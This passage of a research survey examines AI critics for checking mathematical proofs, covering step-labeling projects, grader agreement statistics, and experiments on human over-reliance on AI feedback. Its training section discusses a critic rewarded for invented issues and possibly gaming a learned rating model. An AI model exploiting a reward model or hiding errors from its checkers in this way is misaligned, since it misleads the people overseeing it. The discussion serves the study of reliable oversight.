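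The code was also much shorter than a research paper. ChatGPT's answers averaged fewer than 400 tokens, or about a page, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many lines. In the later code reviewer, access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code helped the model catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. A mathematical critic might also benefit from reading the whole manuscript and the papers it cites. It could then check whether a cited theorem covers the case at hand, and quote the relevant conditions so that the checker can compare them directly.

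## Projects in which people label steps and proofs

AI developers pay people to label mathematical work, and use the labels to train and test critics. These projects cover far more proofs than the experiments described so far. Labelers worked alone in some projects and saw a critic's output in others. No project randomly assigned the critic's help, so they provide weaker evidence about its effects than a controlled trial would.

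### Labeling without a critic

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains 800,000 step labels on model-written solutions to competition problems. Labelers rated each step +1, 0 or −1, using 0 for a step that was not wrong but made no progress. They could also mark that they did not know how to label a step, but rarely did.

In the first phase, labelers often rated several possible next steps, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. In the second phase, they worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first error. OpenAI screened labelers with the same 30 questions. It also gave all of them some solutions with known labels, to check that their ratings matched those labels.

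In one published example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. In step 3 of 16, the model writes 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, but the correct factorization is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The labeler rated the first two steps 0 and the third −1, rated four alternatives to step 3, and stopped after 4 minutes and 38 seconds. Stopping early saved time but left 13 steps unlabeled, so the labels do not show whether the solution contains a second, unrelated error.

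Labeling every step of a harder proof takes much longer. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected labels for all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for olympiad-level problems. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had official solutions and could also consult software and language models, so even this labeling was not strictly unaided. Other people reviewed their labels in three rounds.

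On average, a solution took 90 minutes to label and another 63 to review. For 200 solutions, that comes to 510 hours, which fits the published total of over 500. Labeling took about 10 minutes per step without review, compared with the 3 minutes assumed earlier. At that rate, a 40-step derivation would take more than six hours to read. A critic that reliably narrowed the search could therefore save much more time than the earlier tables show.

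### Steps that follow from an error

Labelers who agree about the mathematics can still label a step differently, because they may treat the consequences of an error differently. In the example from PRM800K, steps 4 to 14 correctly work out the prime factors of 20! and how to find the common factor, without using the mistake in step 3. Steps 15 and 16 use the mistake and reach the answer 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

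PRM800K's labelers did not have to rate those later steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a simpler rule that counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark a later step as incorrect only if it was wrong in itself or depended on an earlier error. Some school examiners instead give credit for correct work that follows from a wrong result. The table applies each rule to the example.

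| Rule | Steps labeled incorrect |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (PRM800K) | 3, with 4 to 16 unlabeled |
| Reject everything after the first error (*AutoPRM*) | 3 to 16 |
| Reject steps that depend on the error (Pandit and colleagues) | 3, 15 and 16 |
| Accept correct work that follows from the error | 3 |

Without an agreed rule, two labelers could differ on 13 of the 16 steps.

A missing case causes a different problem, because there is no written step to mark. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the step that states the incomplete result, or the last step if the whole proof leaves out a case. Another labeler might reasonably mark the step where the proof splits into cases. Choices like these may help explain why the two experts in the study by Fang and colleagues often rejected the same solution but named different first errors.

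The experts who read each proof to the end for Kong and colleagues also suggested corrections. A record like this helps a checker more than the location of a single error, but it takes the labeler more work to produce.

The rule also affects how good a critic appears to be. In the set that Pandit and colleagues built, annotators marked 780 steps as incorrect. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed, so each flawed solution contained about five incorrect steps, many of them probably consequences of one mistake. GPT-5 correctly labeled 94% of the correct steps and 79% of the incorrect ones. When asked only for the first error, it identified the right step in 63% of flawed solutions. The 63% figure is more relevant to a checker who wants to know where a proof first goes wrong.

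GPT-5's score for locating the first error, on the same balanced measure that ProcessBench uses, rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it had to label every step. Other strong models also tended to improve, perhaps because they had to inspect each step more closely. Weak critics passed almost everything. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of incorrect ones.

### Disagreements about omitted detail

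Every proof in ordinary language leaves something out, and labelers must decide when an omission is an error. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) asked graders to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a competition. A proof could skip an easy step or miss an easily settled edge case, but it could not skip heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method. If a model called a nontrivial step trivial, graders were to assume that the model could not prove it.

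Other projects set stricter standards. Pandit and colleagues asked annotators to record every error, however minor. If a proof said that one case was similar to another, the annotators had to check that the same argument worked. The standards also differ on citations. Dekoninck and colleagues let proofs cite any theorem well known enough to have a Wikipedia article. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did not give full marks to a proof that cited a result from a paper without proving it.

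A critic can accept gaps that human annotators catch. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4 applied a theorem about evenly spread sequences but left out one of the cases. Human annotators marked the step as incomplete, while the critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. In another solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and the critic accepted that too. Such a critic would be little help with these gaps, which a person might also overlook.

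A marking scheme can settle some of these questions in advance. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts graded 435 model-written competition proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a scheme for each problem. In one scheme, a proof that did not justify its opening simplification could earn at most 6 points, and one with a flawed lemma at most 5. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

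At least two experts graded 41% of those proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This measure counts grades of 4 and 5 as agreement, even though a proof graded 4 fails and one graded 5 passes under the rule in the Open Proof Corpus.

Experts seem to agree more about answers than about reasoning. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports 144 comparisons between graders on 18 research-level questions.

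| What graders had to judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether there was a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Whether there was a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether the logic was incorrect | 66.7% |
| Exact grade for overall progress, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% |

Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree half the time, so 66.7% agreement is not high. If experts disagree this often about faulty logic, a checker who dismisses a critic's flag may have understood it but applied a different standard of rigor. But 18 questions are too few to estimate how often experts would disagree about research proofs in general.

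### Adding summaries of possible issues

Dekoninck and colleagues employed 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models in four weeks. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. Each judge averaged about 15 proofs a day, including second gradings. If each proof had taken 90 minutes, as step labeling did per solution, each judge would have had to work 23 hours a day.

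After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers added a critic, OpenAI's o4-mini. It described each proof in a few neutral sentences and listed up to four possible issues, most serious first. For each issue, it gave the location, a short explanation and a category, such as a missing edge case.

The researchers favored recall over precision. They prompted the model to report even uncertain issues and to flag every step described as trivial, even if it really was. The limit of four issues kept the list short, but a fatal error could be left out if a proof had many dubious passages. The model gave no verdict, so the judges had to decide whether an issue was serious enough to fail the proof.

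The judges said the summaries made them significantly faster and more accurate at finding errors. Dekoninck and colleagues do not report times or error rates from before and after the change, so the only evidence is the judges' impressions. Those could be right, since the judges had graded proofs with and without the summaries. But in the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a model's review saved no time, and the extra issues they found were of low severity.

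### What the before-and-after test can detect

The researchers also tested whether the summaries had biased the judges. They compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the summaries appeared, and found no significant change. They do not publish the two agreement rates.

This test could detect whether judges had begun to follow the model on most proofs. On a separate set of proofs, o4-mini's verdicts matched the human labels 83.8% of the time. If agreement in the main project was similar, complete deference would have raised it by about 16 percentage points. With 400 proofs before the change and 4,000 after it, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise if agreement increased by about 5 points, and a lower chance if it increased by less.

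A large increase in omission errors could easily stay below that level. Suppose that 570 of every 1,000 proofs are flawed, about the share in the corpus, and that o4-mini passes 80 of these. Judges working alone might miss the error in 8 of the 80. If the summaries led them to search less and they missed 24, their omission errors would triple, but their agreement with o4-mini would rise by only 1.6 percentage points.

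Commission errors could offset even this small rise. The model might list a doubtful issue in its summary but still pass the proof in its verdict. A judge who wrongly accepted the issue would reject the proof and so disagree with the model. The summaries could therefore cause both kinds of mistake without changing overall agreement.

The proofs also changed during the project, because Dekoninck and colleagues added harder problems when the models did well and replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs. If o4-mini made more mistakes on the new proofs, its agreement with the judges would have fallen, which could have hidden a growing tendency among the judges to follow it. The test also cannot detect errors that both o4-mini and the judges would have missed anyway, because they agree on those proofs before and after the change.

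A better test would be to have other judges regrade a random sample without the summaries. The sample would have to be large. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the two reviewers checked the flagged proofs and a random 18 of 371 proofs that a model had judged valid but different from the human version. Even if all 18 had been sound, up to about 15% of the 371 could still have contained errors. For a large collection, lowering that limit to 1% would require a random sample of about 300 proofs with no errors.

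### Why the summaries were left out of one experiment

Dekoninck and colleagues tested *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes several proofs of the same statement and a selection method picks one. In their experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and also chose among them. They did not show summaries in this test.

The model would tend to choose proofs with errors it could not detect, and its summaries would probably omit the same errors. Judges who relied on the summaries might then pass too many of the chosen proofs, making the selection method seem better than it was. The best method raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 47%, a result that would be less convincing if the model that chose the proofs had also written the judges' summaries.

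The same concern applies, to a lesser extent, when o4-mini summarized its own proofs. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 81% of its own proofs and on 83% to 87% of proofs by three other models. The samples were too small to show that the difference was real, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were also least accurate on their own proofs.

### Estimating the judges' error rate

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs in the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate p, the probability that a judge gives the wrong verdict. Since there are only two possible verdicts, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, then

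0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, which has the solutions p ≈ 0.05 and p ≈ 0.95. The second would mean judges were almost always wrong, so the estimated error rate is 5%. The published margin of error for the agreement rate, ±2.6 points, gives a range of about 3.6% to 6.5% for the error rate.

The estimate is too low if judges tend to make the same mistakes. Let s be the probability that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong. The judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − s). Setting this equal to the observed disagreement of 9.6% gives

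p = 0.048 / (1 − s)

| Chance that the second judge is also wrong | Error rate of each judge |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 5% |
| 25% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 9.6% |
| 75% | 19.2% |

Every row is consistent with the same 90.4% agreement, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine which row is correct. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, which raises s. A critic could raise s further, because two judges who read the same summary may both miss an error that the summary omits. Higher agreement after adding a critic would therefore not prove that the labels had improved.

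An average error rate also understates how often judges miss errors. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all the judges' mistakes were of this kind and 57% of the proofs were flawed, the judges would have disagreed on about 17% of the flawed proofs. Each judge would then have missed the error in about 9% of the flawed proofs if their mistakes were independent, or in about 17% if the second judge missed half of the errors that the first missed.

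### Comparing critics with the judges

The researchers also asked models to judge 292 proofs from the corpus, and 36% of these proofs were correct. The table shows how often some of these models' verdicts matched the human labels, with each verdict taken from either one answer or the majority of five.

| Critic | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
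| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

A critic that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, and GPT-4.1 scored lower. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was about as good as a human judge, since two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.

None of these figures is a true accuracy, because the human labels contain mistakes. If judges are wrong 5% of the time and a critic's mistakes are independent of theirs, a critic with accuracy a will match the labels with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). GPT-5's 89.3% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 95% for a judge, so the comparison is valid if the mistakes are independent. But if the critic and the judges miss the same errors, the proofs they both wrongly pass are scored as correct answers by the critic, and its true accuracy is lower than this estimate.

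GPT-5's agreement with the labels fell to 83.6% on 560 solutions to undergraduate competition problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 70.9%, so the results for high-school problems may not apply to more advanced proofs.

Official solutions made little difference to the critics' verdicts. GPT-5's score fell by 0.3 points and o4-mini's rose by 1.4 when the models were given them. But Ma and colleagues found that reference material helped models assign grades from 0 to 7. With an official solution and a marking scheme, o3's average error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96. The scheme shows how many points to deduct for each omission, which matters more for a precise grade than for a verdict.

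### Judging a critic's issues instead of searching

In the projects described so far, labelers still had to read the proof for errors. Shao and colleagues shifted more of that work to the critic. They were training a model for the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check proofs. Experts first scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic learned to list the issues in a proof and predict its score.

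Labeling became slower as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the critic several times on each proof and showed the experts the issues it raised. They say reviewing these issues is easier than finding issues from scratch. That is plausible when a flag names the case to test, as the one on step 5 of the lines proof does.

Several analyses are more likely than one to find a real error. If each has a 40% chance of finding it and the chances are independent, at least one of eight will find it 98% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller because repeated runs tend to miss the same errors. Extra runs also add false alarms.

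Shao and colleagues publish no timing data or comparison between experts with and without the analyses. Their claim fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that a model judges single proposed errors better than whole solutions, but that finding doesn't show the same is true of people. An expert who reviews only the listed issues will still pass a flawed proof if its error is missing from the analyses.

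### Training a critic not to invent issues

At first, the critic's reward depended only on whether its score was close to the expert's:

closeness = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A critic that gave a fatally flawed proof a score of 0 got the full reward even if the error it described did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the critic's analyses and trained a second model to imitate those ratings. An analysis got 1 if all the issues it reported were real, 0.5 if only some were, and 0 if none were. It could also lose marks for inaccurate wording or for a score that did not match the issues it reported. The critic's new reward was the closeness of its score to the correct one, multiplied by the second model's rating.

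The average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted scores as accurately as before. But the ratings came from the second model, and the critic was trained to earn high ratings from that model. So some of the improvement may come from writing analyses that the model rates highly but that are no better. Ratings by experts who played no part in the training would be more convincing.

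The rating also doesn't account for missed errors. An analysis that reports no issues can get full marks for quality even if the proof contains an obvious mistake, so the figure of 0.96 is closer to a measure of precision than of recall.

The closeness term penalizes silence, but not always enough. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the critic gives it a score of 1, the closeness and the reward are both 0. But if the correct score is 0.5 because of a minor gap, a critic that reports nothing and predicts 1 gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A critic that predicts 0.5 and reports the real gap along with one invented issue gets the same reward, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Someone revising the proof would usually learn more from the second critic.

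### Replacing human labels

Shao and colleagues then also automated the review of issues. The critic analyzes each proof many times, and a model repeatedly checks each analysis that reports an issue. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no issues, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

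In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no agreement rate. The finished model's results provide some independent support. Experts gave its best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120. For the problems it fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 of its own checks.

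Those results show that a proof which survives extensive checking is often correct, at least in competitions, but not how many flawed proofs got a score of 1 during training. In the study by Fang and colleagues, experts still rejected about 9% of the textbook solutions that had passed all eight reviews. If a critic trains on flawed proofs labeled as correct, it may become even less likely to flag the errors it missed.

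*ProofVerifier* (2026) combines automatic and human labeling. Several models label each proof, and only unanimous labels go into the training set. People check one slice of the data at a time, and their agreement with the models must reach 75% in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. People labeled the test set, which also includes proofs on which the models disagreed. Without those proofs, the test would probably be too easy.

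The final threshold of 90% is close to the agreement between two judges in the Open Proof Corpus, so a much stricter threshold might be unrealistic. But which way the remaining disagreements go matters as much as how many there are. If half the proofs in a slice are flawed and every disagreement is a flawed proof that the models passed, 90% agreement means the models missed a fifth of the flawed proofs.

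## Experiments on over-trust and ways to reduce it

An agreement test like the one in the Open Proof Corpus cannot show whether a judge followed the critic or reached the same verdict independently. Experiments on automation bias distinguish these cases by having each person judge a case alone, see advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then judge the case again. The researchers then count the changes of mind in each direction.

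### Counting changes of mind

The false alarm on the lines proof wrongly flags step 4 for using the induction hypothesis a second time. Suppose 100 students first judge whether step 4 is sound, and 80 correctly say it is. After reading the flag, 16 of those 80 decide that the step is wrong, so the rate of harmful switches is 20%. Dividing by all 100 students would give 16%, so rates from two experiments are comparable only if they define the denominator the same way. Some students would also change their minds on a second look without a flag. If 4 of 80 initially correct students in a control group do so, their rate is 5%, and the flag raised the rate by 15 percentage points.

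A student who ignored every flag would make no harmful switches but would get no help either, so the experiment also needs correct flags. Suppose 40 students have missed the fault in step 5, and 30 of them recognize it after reading the overlap flag, so the rate of helpful switches is 75%. The gap between this and the 20% rate of harmful switches shows that these students can tell a good flag from a bad one. If both rates were 75%, the students would be accepting flags whether or not they were correct.

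Suppose the critic wrongly tells another 100 students that all steps are correct. Of these students, 60 have already found the fault in step 5, and 9 of those 60 withdraw their objection. The other 40 were already wrong, so the verdict cannot switch them from a right answer to a wrong one, but it can stop them from looking further. Detecting this effect requires a control group that gets the same extra time but no verdict.

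| Students, out of 100 | Extra time only | "All steps correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault at first | 60 | 60 |
| Withdrew the objection | 0 | 9 |
| Found the fault on the second look | 10 | 2 |
| Right at the end | 70 | 53 |

The verdict reduces the number of correct judgments by 17. Of these losses, 9 are harmful switches and 8 are omission errors, which are not included in a count of harmful switches.

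Asking for a judgment first may also reduce the bias that the experiment is meant to measure, because people think about the problem before the advice can influence them. Checkers who open a derivation and its flags together may be more easily swayed.

Counting switches also misses smaller changes of opinion. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a finer measure, the weight of advice:

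weight = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that step 4 is wrong, then raises that to 44% after reading the flag, which in effect puts the chance at 100%. The weight is 24/80 = 0.3, about the average in the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. The student still thinks step 4 is probably sound, so this does not count as a switch, but a second false alarm with the same weight would raise the student's estimate to about 61%.

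### Wrong feedback in mathematics

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that records people's judgments of a mathematical derivation before and after they see a wrong flag. A few studies have given people wrong feedback or explanations in mathematics, but they mostly measured learning.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 mathematics problems. Three groups got language-model feedback that was always right, wrong half the time, or always wrong, and the fourth got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those with none, although they took longer and were more confused. They seem to have noticed the errors and thought harder. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback. Only the groups whose feedback was always right or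 always wrong made significant gains. A real critic is more like the feedback that was wrong half the time, which may be harder to learn to distrust.

*Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people learned from faulty explanations, even ones with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. They gained more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who saw correct explanations. This does not mean they recognized the errors.

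Students can often receive wrong feedback. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model commented on the answers of 70 students in a mock statistics exam. Although it had the correct answers, about 7% of its 2,389 comments contained errors, or between two and three per student on average. Some were obvious, such as rejecting "0.30 euro" when the expected answer was 30 cents. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes an AI tutor for mathematical proof that improved homework scores but not exam results. Over-reliance is one possible explanation, but the study did not measure it.

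More direct evidence comes from short reasoning puzzles. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tend to prompt a wrong intuitive answer. One group worked alone, and another could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

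In one of the experiments, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first judgments, and some would have given a wrong answer anyway, so the 79.8% is not the rate at which people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The 15-point fall is a better guide to the harm.

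Teachers who mark students' work are closer to the people who check derivations. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answer with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and they could work it out from a list that marked each of the five parts right or wrong. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

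When the suggested score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score with the "colleague" label and 1.6 points with the "AI" label. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the distance from the fair score was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggested score was too lenient, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 points with the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

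The label mattered less than the suggested score. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair score, and on average roughly half or more of that error remained under either label. However, no group graded without a suggested score, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused.

The AI label had a clear effect on humanities teachers, but its effect on teachers of mathematics, science and computing was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A false alarm resembles the harsh score because both make sound work look worse than it is, so mathematicians may be no more inclined to accept a false alarm from a model than from a colleague.

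### When wrong work is marked right

The most informative study of false reassurance comes from programming. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) asked students in an introductory course to explain in plain English what pieces of Python code did. An automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong, then showed model answers. The grader was about 87% accurate in normal use, so the researchers produced more mistakes by making it always mark some questions right and others wrong. They interviewed some students as they worked and surveyed others online. The table shows how often the 29 interviewed students correctly judged their own explanations after seeing the mark.

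| Student's explanation | Grader's mark | Student judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 64 of 94 (68%) |
| Wrong | Right | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Right | Right | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Right | Wrong | 29 of 37 (78%) |

Marking a wrong explanation as right lowered the share of correct judgments by 36 percentage points, and marking a right one as wrong lowered it by 20. These are raw figures, but the drop for wrong explanations was also 36 points, from 73% to 37%, in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences.

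In the online survey, students recognized only 2 of the 52 wrong explanations that the grader had marked right. That figure is probably too low, because students had to press a button to report a mistake by the grader, and 17 of the 36 students later said they had not reported every mistake they noticed. With those 17 excluded, the model estimated that students had a 20% chance of recognizing a wrong explanation when the grader marked it right and a 75% chance when the grader marked it wrong.

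Students spent less time on the feedback when the grader had marked their wrong answers correct, about a fifth less in interviews and a third less in the survey. Many skimmed or skipped the model answers. Spending less time was only part of the problem, since even students who spent the same time on the feedback were less likely to admit a mistake if the grader had marked them correct. Some read the model answers and decided that their own wrong explanation was similar. Stronger students recognized fewer of these errors than weaker ones, possibly because they were more confident.

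These students were judging their own work and presumably believed in it before they saw the mark. A mathematician who runs a critic on their own draft is in the same position, whereas a referee isn't attached to the proof. But people who are only reading may struggle too. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most participants had trouble detecting a chatbot's factual errors in science and technology topics, although they had reading materials and could search the internet.

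Language models that review code also seem to verify alarms more than reassurances. Liu and Gao gave models notes about computer programs that falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The false reassurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A person can similarly check a particular step named in a flag, but has no particular place to look when told "all steps correct".

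### Experts under time pressure

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues on reading tissue images does record a first judgment, made without AI help. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on display. They had a time limit for half of the images in each session.

The AI system improved the experts' overall performance but also led them to abandon some correct judgments. Rosbach and colleagues report that experts reversed correct first assessments after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The experts made only one set of unaided estimates, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between readings two weeks apart.

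Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experts also relied more on the AI system when they had less time. Overall, the system's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. A small shift in a referee's confidence could change a decision to accept or reject, even though a similar shift in a percentage may do little harm.

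More experienced experts relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But greater confidence while working with the AI was associated with more reliance on it. Shaw and Nave similarly found that using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its answers led them to make mistakes. How certain a checker feels after reading a critic's report may therefore be a poor guide to whether they should check it again.

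### Explanations that are cheap to check

Giving a reason for a flag should help the checker judge it, but explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), among others, for the finding that explanations lead people to agree with an AI more often whether or not it is right. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which fits this pattern.

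However, Liu and Gao cite evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This could reconcile the findings, since people may judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds when checking it takes almost as much work as solving the problem, but have less reason to skip a check that takes a minute.

The overlap flag on the lines proof is quick to check because it specifies the case to try. The check gives the same result however reliable the critic is, because the two meeting points worked out earlier, (0, 0) and (0, 1), are different.

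The false alarm about step 4 relies on a rule instead, so a student must understand the induction hypothesis to reject it. Making the objection longer and more fluent would not make it easier to test.

Asking the critic for a counterexample would help here. To support the objection, the critic would have to name n lines, no two parallel, that the hypothesis does not cover. No such lines exist, so any example it gave would fail a quick check.

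Some real gaps have no counterexample, such as when a proof relies on a true lemma without proving it. Checkers who accepted only flags with counterexamples would miss these gaps. Quoting the conditions of a cited theorem, as suggested earlier, can help with some other flags, but comparing those conditions with the proof is slower than checking a counterexample.

Better writing can make errors harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues examined an open model before and after training on preferences between answers. They looked only at wrong answers to grade-school problems where a rater had accepted the answer without seeing the model's reasoning. Raters who then read the reasoning rejected 72% of these answers from the model before training and 60% from the model after training. The raters were language models, so the drop may be different for people. Rewriting the reasoning to express an appropriate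 degree of confidence did not help the raters.

In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have registered a trial to test whether contextual cues and explanations help teachers tell good AI grading advice from bad. The trial may provide more evidence from human participants.

### Judging before seeing the flags

The best-known remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this, as well as delaying the advice and letting people choose whether to see it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, report that these interventions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so checkers might avoid them if they had a choice. Zhu and colleagues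 describe such interventions as reducing over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance, so people don't necessarily get better at telling good advice from bad.

The remedy worked less well when Ashktorab and colleagues tried it on a writing task. Thirty-four people each wrote answers for eight customer-support conversations, using a reference document and AI suggestions, some of which contained false statements. The interventions, one of which had people formulate their own answer first, improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from false suggestions. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

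A referee who correctly rejects the lines proof because of step 5 could make the same mistake by copying the false alarm about step 4 into the report. The author would then have to answer both objections. An experiment that counted only changes of verdict would miss this error because the verdict would still be right.

Judging first has a clear advantage for omission errors, because the checker has searched the whole derivation before a lack of flags from the critic can discourage them from looking. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had first tried the problems themselves. But the checker loses the time savings. In the earlier arithmetic, reading every step as well as settling the quiet critic's flags took two extra hours per derivation.

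### Hiding the verdict

Another option is to show the critic's flags or evidence without an overall verdict, as Dekoninck and colleagues did with their summaries. In the fact-checking experiment, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to its evidence brought no significant gain, though in a later round the evidence alone no longer helped.

One variation, suggested by the results for the automatic grader, is to hide the mark until the student has compared their explanation with the model answers. Students would then have less reason to skip the feedback, although Li and colleagues did not test this. Hiding that advice came from an AI would probably help less, since most of the gap in the teachers' scores appeared under either label.

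Removing the verdict prevents a false "all steps correct", but the checker still sees which steps the critic did and did not flag. A list of things to check may even encourage them to stop once they finish it. In a small preliminary test by Liu and Gao, a model judged pairs of programs, one vulnerable and one repaired. Working step by step, it judged both programs correctly in 10 of 30 pairs. With extra facts about the code, it got 11 pairs right, but with the same facts presented as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6. After working through the list, it declared more programs safe.

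Adding a warning would take less work than redesigning the critic's report, but may not be reliable. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which told the model to treat reassurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in the first set of programs, but the gain did not recur in a new set. People may respond to warnings differently than models do, but this result is a reason to test a warning on new material before relying on it.

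### Planting known errors

Project organizers can insert known errors into some derivations to see whether checkers are still looking for mistakes. They can also use these errors to give checkers quick feedback, which is hard with real proofs because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback of this kind can help. Half of the 450 participants got immediate feedback on their answers and a 20-cent bonus. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They still accepted most of the wrong advice, and because they got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment does not show which of them caused the improvement.

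Planted errors can counter omission errors only if the critic does not flag them, because the checker can find flagged errors without searching. The organizers could choose errors that the critic misses or delete its flags on the planted ones. Deleting flags is easier, but the errors may then be more obvious than those a critic misses in practice.

Planted errors also make flawed derivations more common. If 3% of derivations contain an error and the organizers plant one in a random 10% of them, the share with an error rises to about 13%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But a similar remedy in visual search also increased false alarms, so checkers might start to object to sound steps.

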